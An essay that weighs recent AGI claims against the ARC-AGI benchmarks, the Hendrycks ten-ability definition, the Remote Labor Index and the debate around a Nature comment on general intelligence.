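The ARC-AGI series grew out of Chollet's ARC puzzles, which he designed to measure how efficiently a system learns. In the first version, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of input and output grids made of coloured squares. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to colour in every enclosed space, or to continue a pattern behind an object that hides it.

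The ARC tasks were easy for people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent. Early language models scored close to zero. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 87.5 percent, using an enormous amount of computing power.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, released a second version in 2025 with the same kind of grids but harder rules. Between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two solved it. So some people can solve each task, but a typical person may not be able to, since a task could qualify even if eight out of ten people failed. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 85.0 percent. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* puts the cost at 1.87 dollars per task, compared with 13.62 dollars for the previous leader, a Google model that scored 84.6 percent.

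The third version, released in 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out by experimenting what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random scores badly even if it eventually works. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and ARC Prize set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. This leaves out everyone who gave up, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored only 48 percent on the public games.

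At first, the leading models could hardly play the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 on games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent that summer.

In September, ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score for each amount of reasoning that a user can select:

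| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models, even after models learned to finish the games.

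### Is the adapter a patch?

OpenAI had already explained why a harness could matter so much, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness ARC Prize used threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarises a long conversation instead of dropping the oldest part. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

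These settings contain nothing about the games and should help a model with many other long tasks, so they are not a patch. They remove an obstacle that ARC Prize's human players didn't face. The players had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who forgot everything after each move and had only a few notes to go by would probably play badly too.

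With the same standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent, a huge improvement that the harness can't explain. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that many people instead compared Sol's 7.8 percent with the 99.9 percent that Astra scored with a different harness. But the title overstates the case, because settings similar to those behind Astra's 99.9 percent had raised Sol's score only to 38.3 percent. Most of the difference between the two models therefore comes from the models themselves.

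The gap between Astra's two scores still shows a weakness. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. Astra often didn't do this well enough, and it could have the same trouble in any job where it has to rely on its own notes.

A harness would be closer to a patch if people had filled it with tools for these particular games. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find paths, then one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols. Those programs would have been a patch for one game if a developer had supplied them, but Astra worked out for itself that it needed them, which is evidence of a more general ability.

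Companies also have much more reason to look for obstacles when a score is surprisingly low, as OpenAI did when it examined the harness after Sol's result, than when a score is surprisingly high. Agreeing on the tasks in advance doesn't settle how to run them. The Next Web also reports that *Fortune* found OpenAI had changed five other figures on Astra's launch page after publishing it. Astra's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back.

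### ARC Prize's warning

When ARC Prize launched the third version, it said that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect, while real work often has none of these features. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

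ARC Prize gave this warning before any model did well, so it can't fairly be accused of moving the goalposts by repeating it. It had also said that each version would give way to a harder one. But a series designed this way provides no criterion for when to stop. It measures how much of the gap between people and machines remains on one kind of problem. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

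### The ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of list. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Marcus is one of its more than thirty co-authors. The list is taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of ten abilities is worth ten points, and 100 points means AGI.

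| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, including common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Seeing and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and producing sound | 0 | 6 |
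| Speed at simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 already earned full marks for common sense, on questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. Marcus's case against GPT-2 and GPT-3 rested mainly on questions like this. Memory remained a failure. Neither model could retain what it learned in one conversation for the next, so each scored zero for storing new memories.

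Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds for such gaps "capability contortions". A model may hold a whole project in its working memory because it can't store the project anywhere else, or search the web because it can't reliably recall facts. By this account, the adapter that helped Astra is partly a contortion. It lets Astra keep its reasoning for the length of a game, but Astra doesn't get better by playing. This doesn't diminish Astra's score on the games, but it means the score isn't evidence of long-term memory.

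A weakness of the total is that a high score in one area can make up for a zero in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) gives the example of a system that gets 90 percent for speed and nothing for storing memories, yet still earns nine points towards AGI for its speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also examines the use of a plain average. If we instead multiplied the ten scores together and took the tenth root, another standard average, both models would get zero, because each has at least one score of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a system could score 90 percent and still have something like amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

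The list protects well against moving goalposts because psychologists had developed its structure before the dispute about chatbots. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that anyone who wanted to drop an ability after seeing a model's results would have to announce the change. The paper also finds a gap in the definition, which doesn't say whether a model must show an ability without being prompted.

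The scoring is less fixed than the list of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so that testers can use the best tests available and developers can't train their models on the answers. As a result, two testers may give the same model different scores. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website, so we shouldn't treat 57 percent as a measure of today's AI.

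### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent they tested succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

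Nobody chose these projects to trick a chatbot, so they are a better guide to ordinary work than a critic's list of failures. But the index compares Fable 5.2 with a different specialist on each project, and no single person could match them all. A generally intelligent person might score below the model's 41.3 percent, and scoring 100 percent would take far more than ordinary human ability, so the score doesn't show how far the model has come toward general intelligence.

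Astra's results on the two benchmarks are compatible. In a short game with fixed rules, the player sees at once what each action did, whereas a freelance project may involve days of work, large files and a client's taste. Either score alone would give a misleading idea of what Astra can do.

### The *Nature* comment and its critics

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra, that language models already had general intelligence. They didn't rely on any of these lists. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they considered three levels of evidence. The first includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, expert level includes gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several subjects. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which almost no people make. Chen and colleagues concluded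 that models had reached the first two levels and that demanding the third would be unfair.

They are right that a standard nearly every person fails is a poor test of human-level intelligence. But they published their levels after models had reached two of them, so their argument lacks the protection of a list fixed in advance.

They also reject the requirement that a system learn efficiently, which is central to ARC-AGI. Daily Nous quotes their reply to the complaint that models learn from far more examples than children do. They wrote that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. ARC Prize, by contrast, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. Two people could therefore agree about everything a model has learned and how long it took, and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

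People also disagree about whether general intelligence requires autonomy. Chen and colleagues compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which could count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. In the discussion on Daily Nous, Will Conner objected that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. The ten abilities in the Hendrycks definition don't include autonomy, though the ARC games require players to discover a goal. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the *Nature* comment switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and suggests that the question itself is the bigger problem.

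In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to the comment. They argue that success even on many benchmarks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, because companies train for benchmarks and different processes can produce the same answers. In one experiment, models and people often gave news sources the same ratings. The ratings alone did not show that people became less certain when the evidence was poor, while the models stayed confident.

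That is a good reason to vary the conditions of a test, but the reply is in tension with Marcus's own bet, in which doing eight listed tasks counts as strong evidence of generality. He could answer that a panel asking open-ended questions about a new film is harder to prepare for than a benchmark. Part of the reply is also out of date. It played down AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics as mostly quick searches through existing techniques, and noted that some of the problems were merely obscure. That last point doesn't apply to Navier–Stokes, which is a famous problem.

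### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said, speaking for himself, "I do think we're there". Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test. Huang had defined AGI in March as the ability to create a company worth a billion dollars, but he didn't mention that definition in September, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to call it AGI. Such an incentive would be a reason to look for other evidence, but it wouldn't show that Huang was wrong.

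The AGI Society, which organises an annual research conference on AGI, checked Astra against a long list of proposed tests, including Turing's imitation game, the ARC games and the Marcus–Brundage tasks. It found evidence of ability in several areas, but nobody had directly tested Astra in others. For the imitation game, it had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. It also warned against giving Astra credit for what other systems do. The Navier–Stokes solution came from a more capable internal model, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI can build than of whether Astra is AGI.

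Marcus complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and pointed to the ten tasks in his bet. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the Hendrycks definition, which describes a well-educated adult, but then turned to a list that includes Nobel-calibre discoveries. The accusation is partly fair, because the bet's tasks set a higher standard than that definition, and failing some of them wouldn't show that Astra falls below a well-educated adult. But Marcus wrote the tasks down long before Astra existed, so he didn't invent them to exclude it.

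Others also confuse the two standards. Roytburg describes the ten tasks as a way to make the Hendrycks definition tangible, and lists an Oscar-calibre screenplay among the things a well-educated adult can write. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI" by that standard. Halperin had recently spent three hours supervising GPT-5.6 while it moved his playlists to Spotify. His complaint about that older model is fair, but moving playlists isn't on either list.

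Forrester, a consulting firm, reached the opposite verdict using criteria it had published in August 2025. It asked whether a system could teach itself, collaborate and build tools, and judged that Astra just about qualified for the lowest of its four grades of AGI. Forrester deserves credit for writing down the criteria a year earlier, but its lowest grade requires only that a system work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is much less than most people mean by "general".

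A company's money can also depend on which standard people use. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (Scientific American, *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*). Brockman gave only his personal opinion. The Next Web (2026) noted that OpenAI's official account announced Astra with a list of benchmark results, without using the term "AGI".
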